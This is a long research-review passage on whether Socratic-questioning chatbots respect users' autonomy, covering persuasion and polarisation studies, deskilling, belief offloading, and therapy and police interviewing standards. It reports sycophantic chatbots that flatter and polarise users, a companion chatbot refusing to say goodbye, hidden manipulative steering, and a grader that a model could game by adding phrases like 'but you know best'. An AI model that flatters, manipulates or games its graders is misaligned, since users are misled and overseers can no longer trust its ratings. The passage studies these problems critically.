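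Asking people to explain how a policy they support would work may moderate their views, but chatbot designers can't count on it. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people for such an explanation, step by step. Many found that they couldn't give one, and their views became more moderate. People who only listed their reasons for supporting the policy didn't moderate, which suggested that the kind of explanation matters. In 2021 other researchers tried three times to repeat the result and failed to find the moderation.

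### Questions or arguments?

A chatbot could also try to change someone's opinion by arguing instead of asking questions. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that a chatbot that argued reduced polarisation by about 20 percentage points, and the effect was still significant a month later. That looks at least as durable as the mixed results on deliberation.io, although the two researchers measured different things.

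Hruschka and Appel (2026) came closer to a direct comparison. In two experiments, 1,035 American adults talked to a chatbot about either a divisive topic, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, or a non-political one. One version of the chatbot argued bluntly against their views, while another argued against them but was more accepting and asked questions. People who heard counterarguments ended up with less extreme views than people who had discussed a non-political topic. The friendlier version also made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them and readier to recognise that their own knowledge might be limited.

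So the questions may have improved people's attitudes to their opponents more than they changed people's own opinions. But this chatbot was polite and argumentative as well as inquisitive, so it is hard to say which of these qualities made people warmer. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that interactive chats meant to make people think harder about the argument persuaded them hardly any better than a single generic message on the same subject. Nearly 3,700 adults took part, and the subjects were immigration and what schools should teach, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

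Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested self-persuasion in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They had 527 American Democrats and Republicans write about issues such as postal voting and oil drilling. Some argued for their own view while a chatbot argued the other side. Others had to argue against their own view while the chatbot defended it. The chatbot was either combative and tried to win the argument, or collaborative, with openings such as "Help me see what I'm missing". A small group instead wrote an essay alone on one side or the other.

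People who argued for their own view and heard the chatbot's objections moved further towards the other side than the devil's advocates did, and their feelings about the two sides also grew closer together. The researchers had expected the devil's advocates to change most, because they were inventing arguments for the other side. The difference between the groups was small, about 0.2 standard deviations on each measure. Arguing with the chatbot also shifted people's opinions 0.43 standard deviations more than writing an essay in favour of their own view did. At least in the short run, arguments from other people or a machine are more persuasive than arguments people come up with themselves.

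The chatbot seems to have hindered the devil's advocates, who showed less understanding of the other side than people who wrote the same kind of essay alone, by about half a standard deviation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people found it discouraging to argue against their own beliefs while an eloquent chatbot defended those beliefs. About one in six of the devil's advocates never really argued the assigned side. The collaborative chatbot hindered them less than the combative one did, but among people arguing for their own view, the chatbot's manner made no clear difference.

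Two weeks later, the people who had argued for their own view had lost their warmer feelings, at least when the researchers asked them about a new topic. The devil's advocates had become slightly better at seeing other people's perspectives in general, though they had shown no such gain on the day. Zhu and colleagues think people may forget the chatbot's arguments sooner than the ones they made up themselves. This pattern comes from an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, and about a third of the participants had dropped out by the two-week follow-up, so it needs another experiment.

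The experiment wasn't quite a test of Socratic questioning, because the chatbot always argued for something. If it had only asked the devil's advocates questions, it wouldn't have displaced their own arguments. But the experiment does show that knowing a chatbot makes people think isn't enough to predict its effect. Users who have to defend a view, attack it or explain it to a polite interviewer all think about it, but they end up with different opinions.

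The effects of one conversation often fade, whatever method the chatbot uses. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), 1,983 Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that could play a member of their own party who disagreed with them or a member of the other party who agreed with them. Most of the reductions in polarisation had disappeared a month later.

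### A comparison with citizens' meetings

Researchers need a standard for judging whether a change of opinion is good or bad. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as this standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed these polls in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had time to consider an issue properly. Organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

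This standard is attractive because people can accept it without agreeing on the right answer. A conservative and a socialist who may never agree about taxes might still agree that a fair discussion is a legitimate way to change one's mind. If chatbots shift opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do, that is some evidence that the chatbots are informing people rather than misleading them.

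Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as voting systems, tax, climate policy and how chatbots should behave. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of these, then had each person talk to one of six leading language models. Three quarters talked about the proposals, and the rest, a control group, talked about travel. The conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

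Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The control group showed no such pattern, so people weren't changing their answers just because they had spent time with a chatbot. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10, but some of that is normal variation when people answer the same question twice.

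Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbots didn't bring people's opinions closer together. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points after the polls but grew by a negligible 0.03 after the conversations. People's opinions were also slightly more spread out after talking to a chatbot, though not clearly more so than in the control group.

Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the chatbots were more sycophantic than a stranger from the other party would be. People in a deliberative poll may also simply move towards the views of the others in the room. A retired miner who has spent a weekend with a climate activist may not want to disappoint the activist, and the effects of social pressure can look much like the benefits of discussion. Hewitt and colleagues caution that two processes can move opinions in the same direction for different reasons, and say they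 don't want developers to train models to match the polls.

The models in this experiment were ordinary assistants with no instructions to be Socratic. Their failure to reduce polarisation suggests that discussing politics with an AI doesn't always produce Enríquez's result. But Enríquez's results can't pass the same test yet either, since nobody has compared what people conclude after Socratic questioning with what they conclude after a deliberative poll.

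### Feeling in control

Participants on deliberation.io reported about the same sense of agency whichever group they were in, and Enríquez takes this to suggest that the Socratic dialogue preserved their autonomy. Autonomy matters a great deal to the platform's builders. In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues promise that its AI will support human judgement, and say that democratic decisions must come from free and informed choices, not from "algorithmic manipulation or coercion". The platform is no longer used only for research. Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues report that in July 2025 Washington became the first American city to adopt it.

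It is worth measuring how much control people feel they have, because a chatbot that badgered or cornered them would probably make them feel less in control, just as the companion chatbot that refused to say goodbye made some people angry. It would have been a serious problem with the design if the participants had felt pushed, but they apparently didn't.

But people can be wrong about whether they are judging for themselves. If manipulation is hidden, as Susser and colleagues hold, a successfully manipulated person will feel free. The witnesses who remembered broken glass after hearing the word "smashed" presumably felt that they were just remembering. We would expect equal felt agency whether the chatbot had respected people's autonomy or steered them skilfully, so we can't use it to tell which happened.

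A chatbot that corrects grammar leaves people's opinions alone, while the Socratic chatbot changed some people's opinions on abortion. If both groups felt equally in control, perhaps the people who changed their minds did so entirely on their own, or perhaps questions about agency don't detect this kind of influence. To find out, researchers would need a group that talked to a chatbot the researchers knew to be manipulative, such as one with a hidden aim and slanted questions. Feeling in control would be some evidence of autonomy if that group felt less in control, but very little if they felt as free as everyone else.

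There are reasons to expect the second result. Hewitt and colleagues found that people rated some models as much more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, yet the models influenced them about equally. People are also bad at noticing bias that suits them. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) describes experiments in which people thought a flattering chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, though both were equally slanted. The flattering chatbot also made them more extreme and more certain.

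A good conversation isn't always pleasant. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, participants found the conversations that maintained or improved the quality of the discussion less satisfying. A company that judged a chatbot's safety by how satisfied users were or how much agency they felt might remove the questions that did people the most good.

Averages can also hide a problem, because the average might barely change if most participants felt completely free and a few felt cornered. The most important people to look at are those whose opinions changed most, particularly those who were open to elite cues. They may have felt as free as the rest because they are used to taking their opinions from others and don't experience it as a loss of control.

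A better test would look at people's reasons. Researchers could ask participants why they changed their minds, and see whether they mention anything about abortion or guns or can only say that the conversation made them think. They could also check whether the new opinion survives more questions, which is roughly what Koralus means by equilibrium. The mixed results after a month are a little worrying, though people may return to their old opinions because their usual friends and newspapers influence them, or because they thought again and preferred their first answer.

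The simplest addition would be to tell participants afterwards how the chatbot tends to affect people's opinions. Someone who had softened her views on abortion could read the transcript, learn that the chatbot's questions usually make people more moderate, and say whether she still held her new opinion. If she did, and could explain why, that would be much better evidence of autonomy than her report that she had felt in control.

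## Does regular questioning strengthen or weaken a user's own judgement?

Most people in those experiments talked to a chatbot only once. The woman with the lamb may use hers every evening, and after a year she would have answered several hundred questions about what she eats and why. By then, an effect too small to notice in ten minutes could have greatly strengthened or weakened her judgement.

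A user who is questioned regularly may get better at judging for herself, as people get better at most things they practise. Lara and Deckers designed SocrAI "to help the agent learn to reason ethically" (quoted by Landes and colleagues). *Addressing Autonomy Risks in Generative Chatbots with the Socratic Method* (2025) also presents questioning as a way to protect users' autonomy.

Or she may come to rely on the chatbot for the questions, much as people who get birthday reminders from their phones stop remembering the dates themselves. Good judgement includes noticing that a question needs answering, as well as answering it. If the chatbot always raises the issue first, she gets practice only in answering. She may also start to think about food in the chatbot's terms instead of her own.

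Both predictions are about what she can do without the chatbot. Suppose the service is down for a week and her sister-in-law suggests veal for Christmas. If a year of questions has strengthened her judgement, she will think of the calves without a prompt. If it has weakened her judgement, the issue won't occur to her, or she will put off thinking about it until the chatbot is back.

### Skills that fade

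The case for questioning starts from the concern that ready answers may weaken people's own judgement. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* distinguishes AI that replaces a person's thinking from AI that supports it, and argues that how people hand over mental work matters more than how much they hand over. Users have trouble telling the two kinds of AI use apart because the benefit is immediate, while any harm comes later and is hard to trace.

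Medicine provides a worrying example. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before the AI system was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods, but one would expect such a drop if the doctors had got used to waiting for the marks.

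People can lose a skill without losing judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out that people who navigate by GPS are no worse off for being unable to steer by the stars. They think a lost skill matters when a person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what she values or act on those values. The woman can safely forget how to convert ounces into grams, but if she forgot how to decide what she owes to animals, she would have to adopt somebody else's values.

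### Tutors that hold back the answer

Schools have tested questioning most thoroughly, because exams show what students can do without the tool. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Some practised maths with an ordinary chatbot, some with a tutor that gave hints but not the solution, and the rest with only their books and notes.

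During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127% higher. In a later exam without help, the students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor's students did about the same as that group. Holding back the answer seems to have prevented the harm, but it didn't make students any better at maths than practising with books did.

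Even the comparison between the two chatbots doesn't fully isolate the effect of questioning, because teachers had given the tutor the correct solutions and lists of common mistakes, while the ordinary chatbot often got the problems wrong. The students also misjudged their own progress. Those who had used the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. A user's feeling that a questioning chatbot has improved her thinking is therefore weak evidence that it has.

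Other trials have had better results. In 2025 Gregory Kestin and colleagues reported that 194 physics students at Harvard learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from a lively, well-designed class on the same material. But the trial didn't include a chatbot that simply answered, so it doesn't show how much the tutor's questions contributed. In the same year, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi tested an AI maths tutor on 165 pupils in British schools, with human tutors checking its messages. Pupils who used the AI tutor solved 66.2% of new problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for pupils who had human tutors alone. The human tutors particularly praised the AI's Socratic questions, and some said they had learned new techniques from it.

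None of these trials lasted long enough to show what a year of questioning does. Maths also has right answers, as Socrates' geometry lesson did, but any test of whether the woman's moral judgement had improved would have to assume something about what good moral judgement is.

*The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* nevertheless argues that in demanding tasks such as analysis and evaluation, AI should only ask questions, raise objections and prompt students to justify themselves, because students learn these skills by doing them. The argument is plausible, but the evidence cited is preliminary, and one of the studies tested a whole teaching programme rather than questioning alone. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning* adds, much as Richter did, that a tutor that always agrees removes the resistance students need for practice to have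 lasting effects.

In *An Exploratory Qualitative Study of Postgraduate Nursing Students’ Experiences of Using GenAI*, half of the students had told a chatbot to question them about nursing leadership instead of giving them the answers. They said this showed them what they did and didn't know, though two complained that it took time and some getting used to. They had chosen the method and reported on it themselves, so their approval is weak evidence of how it would affect someone who only wanted an answer.

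### Questions with advice and without it

A chatbot that only asks questions may not be the best way to get people to think. In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) asked 80 people whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote down their thoughts alone. The others talked for at least five minutes to a chatbot that only asked questions, only gave advice, or combined the two. Two raters, who didn't know how the groups differed, then counted the reasons and strategies in each text.

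People whose chatbot combined questions with advice gave significantly more reasons than any other group. They also revealed more about themselves than people who got advice alone. Some of those who got only questions said the questions were hard to answer and "weren't really going anywhere". The result favours SocrAI, which would also supply information, over a chatbot instructed only to answer every question with another question.

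The count included any strategy that came up in the conversation, even those the chatbot suggested, which is a weakness. But the advice-only group also heard plenty of strategies and still scored lower, so the combination probably did draw more out of people. The result doesn't show whether they would have reasoned any better the following week without the chatbot. As in the Turkish trial, people didn't notice the difference. The groups gave similar ratings for how deeply they had thought and how many new insights they had gained.

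Valdemar Danry and colleagues found a similar benefit in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), in which 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. The AI system always had the right answer. People caught more of the flawed statements when the system phrased its explanation as a question than when it gave the explanation directly. Again, the researchers measured how well people did while they had the system's help.

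These people were also new to the questions. A person who faces much the same question every evening can learn to get past it without thinking, as most people do with cookie notices. Lara and del Valle concede that dialogue alone doesn't make anyone reflect, because a user's answers can keep repeating her strongest immediate desires, so they want the chatbot to be more inquisitive. But after a hundred evenings the woman may well type "kindness" before she has finished reading, and then the questions will have no effect on her judgement.

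The habit of expecting answers can be strong. Park and colleagues released a chatbot that asked questions of people choosing a research career, and in 223 conversations, most users treated it as a source of direct answers. Those who kept doing so were about half as engaged as those who took up its questions.

### Borrowed words

People who do engage with the questions run a different risk, which some researchers call belief offloading. This means using an AI system to form, keep or revise one's beliefs, so that they come to depend partly on the system. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss it as a danger of their own prototype, CONSIDER.

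CONSIDER is for people who want to think about a divisive issue such as abortion or immigration. A chatbot first asks the user what she believes, why, and how strongly. It then summarises her position, and she confirms or corrects the summary. A second AI agent uses the summary to construct an opposing set of values, and a third argues with her from those values and asks about her reasons. Finally, other models analyse the conversation and show her where the two sides agreed, which moral concerns came up, and how ready she was to admit uncertainty. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues want users to understand their own values better, whether or not they change their minds.

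They think the risk of belief offloading is greatest when the chatbot summarises the user's position. Suppose the woman with the lamb says that her family always has lamb at Easter, that her father used to carve it, and that she can't picture the day with a nut roast. The chatbot replies, "You place cultural tradition above animal welfare." She more or less agrees, but the summary leaves out her father, and she never ranked one value above another. After a year of such summaries, she may tell friends that lamb matters to her as a cultural tradition, and believe she has always seen it that way.

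Asking the user to confirm the chatbot's summary of her view is a partial check, as Hohnen-Ford and colleagues say, because she has to compare the summary with what she thinks. She would object if it called her indifferent to animals, but she is less likely to object to a phrase that is roughly right and sounds more intelligent than her own. If she had no clear view before the conversation, she has nothing to compare the summary with. She may also stop checking after the chatbot has been right many times. A designer could reduce the danger by having her write the summary, with the chatbot asking only about the gaps.

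Borrowing words isn't always bad. People have always taken moral vocabulary from parents, clergy and newspapers, and the woman may find that "sentience" expresses something she had long felt about animals but couldn't put into words. But one system can now offer the same words to millions of people, in private and as a description of what they already think. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues cite evidence that, with repeated use, a system's framing can shape people's values without their noticing, but they call the extent of belief offloading in everyday use an open question. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026, and their seminar produced the list of risks, but nobody has yet tested its effects on ordinary users.

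The experts also worried that chatbots could displace conversations with people, since arguing with a chatbot is easier and users may come to prefer it. The woman might discuss lamb with CONSIDER all winter and never raise it with her vegan niece, who would get upset but might also tell her something about the family that she couldn't learn from a chatbot. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues therefore describe the system as preparation for real conversations. Questions may even help make people attached to a chatbot. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) examined Reddit discussions and concluded that chatbots give emotional support partly by prompting people to reflect. They also found a tension between support and dependency. The researchers acknowledge that people who post on Reddit about their chatbots aren't typical users. Still, someone who feels that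 only a chatbot asks her good questions has a reason to keep going back to it.

### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest body of evidence on what people delegate to chatbots in ordinary use. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations and rate them for three ways in which a conversation might disempower a user.

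| Risk | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The chatbot confirms or supplies a false picture of the world | It tells a user that a government plot against him is real |
| Distorted value judgements | The user lets the chatbot decide what is right or good | She says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Distorted actions | The user lets the chatbot make and word personal decisions | He sends its romantic messages unchanged and returns for the next one |

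Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and the other two were rarer. But if people hold 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, that rate would produce 76,000 severe cases of distorted beliefs a day. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. When Sharma and colleagues counted moderate cases as well as severe ones, they found at least one of the three risks in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

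These figures describe the potential for harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer, with 0.048% of conversations showing a user adopting a distorted belief and 0.018% showing one acting against their own values. Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. A person who has gradually adopted a chatbot's values is unlikely to do that.

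Nearly all the users in the value-judgement cases had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and few disputed the reply. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattering replies more highly.

None of this shows that ready verdicts make people worse at judging. Sharma and colleagues chose to measure what happened to users during a conversation, not the abilities they retained, and they looked at each conversation separately. Claude's severity ratings are also rough. They fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The potential for disempowerment seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had rated, though this may be because different people were leaving ratings or because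 users had become more willing to confide.

### When the chatbot hands the question back

Under the rules that Sharma and colleagues gave the rating model, returning a question to the user counts as respecting her autonomy. In one of their examples, a user asks about leaving a partner who doesn't share the user's hobby, hiking. The chatbot says that only the user can decide, and asks what feels true about the relationship apart from hiking. This response gets the best possible rating, no risk of distorted value judgements. In another example, the chatbot tells a user that it was disrespectful to stop replying to someone after three dates, which is rated a mild risk.

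The reply about hiking is less neutral than it was rated. Before asking its question, the chatbot says that "what matters is whether this incompatibility affects your overall happiness and connection", which is a view about what relationships are for. Someone who thinks that couples should keep their promises even when they are unhappy would reject that view, but the chatbot asks the user to apply it as if it were settled.

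Handing a question back can also be evasive. A person who asks whether she was rude may have thought about it all week and want to know how it looks to someone else. An honest opinion with reasons would give her something new to argue against, which "What do you think?" does not, and Sharma and colleagues themselves treat a user's pushback as a healthy sign. Park and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since people reasoned most when the chatbot contributed something as well as asking. However, under the rules a chatbot can also earn a good rating by offering several perspectives, without answering with a question.

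In a third example, with higher stakes, a user asks what a good person does when a friend is in an abusive relationship. The chatbot asks what the user has considered and what matters most to them, and again gets the best rating. These are good questions if the user is torn between helping and interfering. But a user who doesn't know that leaving can be the most dangerous time for a victim, or where to find a refuge, needs that information before examining their values. Sharma and colleagues accept that immediate safety should come before empowerment in a crisis.

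A rating system that rewards a chatbot for returning the question to the user can also teach it to do so only for show. In a separate test, Sharma and colleagues used a grader to decide whether responses were disempowering, and found that it sometimes rated identical advice differently because one response added a phrase such as "but you know best". A chatbot trained on such ratings could learn to tell the woman exactly what to think about lamb and then ask how that felt to her.

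### Making people answer first

A chatbot could also wait to answer the question until the user has committed to her own answer. People seldom choose this order. *A Preliminary Set of Principles to Support Learning* cites an OpenAI report which found that college students use ChatGPT most often to start papers and projects, though they could make a first attempt alone and then use it to improve the result. Some researchers have therefore tried requiring users to answer first.

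Most of their work builds on *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos. Doctors already used "cognitive forcing", techniques such as checklists that interrupt a quick diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues applied the idea to AI to "compel people to engage more thoughtfully". They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was sometimes wrong. Some people saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the suggestion, or click to see it.

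People who faced one of these obstacles copied fewer of the AI's mistakes than people who saw the suggestion and explanation at once. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most. On average, the obstacles helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, even though the second group is less likely to think without being compelled to.

Avoiding a mistake with an AI's help does not necessarily improve a person's later judgement. Gajos and Lena Mamykina tested this in their 2022 paper *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, again with decisions about food. When people saw the AI's recommendation and explanation before choosing, they chose better but learned nothing. When they had to choose before seeing the recommendation, they also learned nothing, apparently because they could check whether they had been right and move on. They learned only when the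 AI gave them relevant information without a recommendation and left them to work out the answer.

This is encouraging for a chatbot like SocrAI, which gives information and never reaches a verdict. But people can still learn when an AI recommends an answer. In 2025 Buçinca and colleagues reported an experiment with 628 people. For some of them, the AI explained how its choice differed from the one it predicted they would make. These people became better at deciding alone than people whose AI only justified its own choice. An answer that takes account of a person's reasoning can evidently teach her something, as a good question can.

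Committing to an answer first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI system. Those who had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful, though the extra step didn't make them any slower.

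A moral question could have the same effect. Suppose the chatbot makes the woman state what she owes to animals before it tells her anything about how farmers raise sheep. If she types "nothing" because she wants to get on with dinner, she may then feel obliged to defend that answer. She would have been freer to think if the chatbot had let her say that she didn't know. Whether this requirement is coercive depends on what she loses by refusing, but it can be bad for her judgement even when meeting it takes only a few seconds.

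Designers can prompt thought without forcing anyone to answer. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* tested a chatbot that answered questions in full but ended with a hint at something else the user might ask about. Its users put more effort into gathering information and forming an opinion than users of simpler chatbots, and considered more perspectives. The recipe chatbot could give the woman her recipe and mention at the end that sheep farmers disagree about how old a lamb should be at slaughter. She would then have to come up with the question herself, which she never gets to practise with a Socratic chatbot. But she could also ignore the hint, as could anyone else who would rather not think about it. Forcing people to answer does reach those users, but it helped them least in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment.

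## What professional standards, company rules and laws already limit such questioning?

Therapists, counsellors and police officers also question people who would rather not think about something, and their professions have rules about how much pressure they may apply. A chatbot could follow some of these rules more easily than a person can. Other rules work only because somebody trains and supervises the questioner, or because the person answering has agreed to the conversation.

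### Changing minds or guiding discovery

Cognitive behavioural therapy treats problems such as depression partly by having people test the beliefs that keep them unhappy. Its therapists use Socratic questioning, and in the early 1990s many of them taught it as a way to change patients' minds. Christine Padesky, an American psychologist, objected in a 1993 talk in London. In *Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, Padesky (2019) again argues that therapists should use the questions to guide discovery instead.

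Her example is a depressed man called Stuart, who says he is a complete failure in every way. One therapist reminds him of his successes to change his mind. Another helps him work out what he would like to do differently. He says he would like to talk and laugh more with his children, and agrees to try it that week. The first therapist may have been right about the successes, but had chosen the conclusion before the conversation began.

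*Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual* (Padesky, 2020) lets supervisors score guided discovery. The therapist asks for information, listens, summarises what the client has said, and then asks what the client makes of it. Raters give each stage up to four points, and a total of eight out of 16 counts as competent. Padesky wants therapists to follow the evidence without a predetermined endpoint, and to be as curious about facts that don't fit their theory as about facts that do. To get the highest marks, they must also avoid supplying the conclusion themselves. A client who keeps saying "Yes, but..." has usually just heard advice or a conclusion the therapist drew for them.

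Padesky also tells therapists to be a "humble parrot" and repeat the client's exact words. If a client says she had a tough week and the therapist calls it challenging, the client has to stop and check whether that is what she meant, and may wonder whether the therapist thinks she can't cope. A chatbot can follow this rule perfectly, for instance by quoting exactly what the woman with the lamb said about her neighbour's dog. It can also wait through the long silences Padesky recommends, because it doesn't get impatient. Padesky prefers clients to write the final summary themselves.

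The therapist's judgement about what to ask is harder for a chatbot to copy. One of Padesky's clients said that his life lacked meaning and talked for ten minutes without mentioning his wife or children. The therapist asked how they fitted in, and he began to cry. Padesky notes that another client might have said this wasn't the kind of meaning he was looking for. The therapist had noticed an omission, but had to be ready to learn that it wasn't important.

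So guided discovery isn't neutral. Padesky wants therapists to look for the beliefs and habits that tested models of depression or anxiety predict, and to choose closing questions that are likely to give the client hope. This is reasonable with someone who has come for help with depression. But a person who wants to cook lamb hasn't asked for treatment, and there is no tested model of a disorder to guide questions about her beliefs.

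Padesky adds that therapists shouldn't use the method all the time, because constant questioning gets the client nowhere. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Socratic Inquiry*, have the opposite worry, that therapy chatbots comfort people when they ought to be questioning them. They built a planner that decides at each turn whether the chatbot should ask a question and what kind, and they count more frequent questioning as an improvement. They tried to keep the questions open and non-directive, and threw out about three quarters of those they had generated for training. But by "non-directive" they mean avoiding prescriptive phrases such as "you should", so a leading question like "What have you overlooked about the lamb?" would meet their standard.

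Even in therapy, the evidence for Socratic questioning is thin. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review of the research, reports that it seems to reduce depression from one session to the next, especially in pessimistic patients, but that nobody has studied whether patients are better off when therapy ends. Padesky reports that it is one of the hardest skills for therapists to learn, which is a reason to doubt that a company can give it to a chatbot with a paragraph of instructions.

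### When a counsellor may steer

Motivational interviewing, developed by the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick, is a style of counselling for people who are unsure whether to change, such as heavy drinkers. The counsellor asks open questions and listens sympathetically, but deliberately takes more interest in the client's reasons for changing than in the reasons for carrying on, so that clients persuade themselves to change. Miller (2012), in *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, explains that this works only if clients don't feel coerced.

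They are therefore steering people by asking questions, and need a rule about when they may do it. Miller asks counsellors to choose consciously in each case between steering and equipoise, which means taking care not to favour either outcome. He would stay in equipoise with someone deciding whether to have children. He would steer a man who injects a mixture of heroin and methamphetamine, and is inclined to steer a drunk driver, who endangers other people. He is less sure about a teenager wondering whether to use condoms.

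For doubtful cases, Miller likes a test devised by his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who is on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help to pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion. She would presumably mind if the client were a sex offender thinking about new victims, but not if the client couldn't decide about having a baby.

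The test gives no clear answer about eating lamb. People who regard dinner as a private matter will compare it to having children, while people who think sheep have rights will compare it to drunk driving, because somebody else gets hurt. Counsellors also disagree with each other. UNC School of Medicine (2025) lists, as one possible case for neutrality, a woman sent for treatment by a court after her third conviction for drunk driving.

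Miller recommends that a counsellor who chooses equipoise give equal attention to the pros and cons in every question, follow-up, compliment and summary. Counsellors can fail to do this despite good intentions. Carl Rogers, the best-known advocate of counselling that follows the client's lead, denied that he rewarded some remarks more than others, but in 1966 Charles Truax analysed transcripts of Rogers's sessions and found that he did. Checking a chatbot this way would be much easier, since the company already has millions of transcripts and could count how often the chatbot follows up reasons for eating lamb and reasons against it.

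Giving both sides equal attention may still influence a person's decision. In 2015 Miller and Gary Rose reviewed the research on weighing pros and cons and concluded that it tends to make undecided people less committed to changing. If that is right, a balanced conversation about meat would, on average, make undecided people more likely to keep eating it.

Counsellors who are staying neutral should say so. According to UNC School of Medicine, Miller and Rollnick would tell the client that the counsellor wants to help explore the dilemma, will remain neutral until the client decides, expects the process to be uncomfortable, and will help the client go ahead with whatever they choose. If the client asks "What would you do?", the counsellor sympathises and reminds them of this agreement. A chatbot could easily give the same explanation at the start, so that users would know it was withholding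 its opinion on purpose.

Miller and Rollnick also think it unethical to use motivational interviewing to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic or recruit people for research. That would seem to forbid a seller of meat substitutes from using it on people who want a lamb recipe. But Black and Forsberg (2020), in *Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care*, doubt that the method's own values, which include compassion and respect for autonomy, are enough to prevent misuse. For example, a cancer specialist may sincerely but wrongly believe that another round of chemotherapy is best for a patient, and steer the patient towards it out of compassion.

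Miller and Rollnick's second defence is that the method can't work unless the change fits the client's own goals or values. Black and Forsberg find this implausible. If the counsellor draws out remarks that favour the change and passes over those against it, the client may decide without properly considering good reasons to refuse. They accept that this is sometimes manipulative and sometimes justified even so, for instance to encourage people with HIV to tell their sexual partners about the risk of infection. However, they don't want individual counsellors or institutions to make that judgement alone. A company that decided by itself to steer its users away from meat would be doing what they warn against, with far more people than any clinic has as clients.

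### Facts, not a confession

Police officers have stronger reasons than therapists to press people, but also a worse record. The Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Principles on Effective Interviewing for Investigations and Information Gathering* (2021) are usually called the Méndez Principles, after Juan Méndez, a former UN Special Rapporteur on Torture. The principles call on officers to stop using accusatory, coercive and manipulative questioning to get confessions, and instead to build rapport and aim to find out facts.

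The argument against coercion is practical as well as moral. People who feel coerced tend to resist, and if the pressure continues, they may give false information or a false confession. Coercion can also interfere with their memory. The police in England and Wales moved away from coercion in 1992, when they adopted a method called PEACE (planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, evaluation). Officers using it are supposed to keep an open mind and ask open questions that don't lead the witness. *From interrogation to conversation*, in The Psychologist, explains that such questions make people think harder about their answers than yes-or-no questions do. A United Nations manual for its own police describes the Méndez Principles as the first minimum international requirements for lawful interviewing.

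The rule about confessions applies well to a questioning chatbot. A chatbot that keeps asking the woman about sheep until she says she feels guilty is pressing her for a confession, and she may give a false one to get her recipe. The police can sometimes discover from other evidence that a confession is false, but nobody can check whether she really feels guilty.

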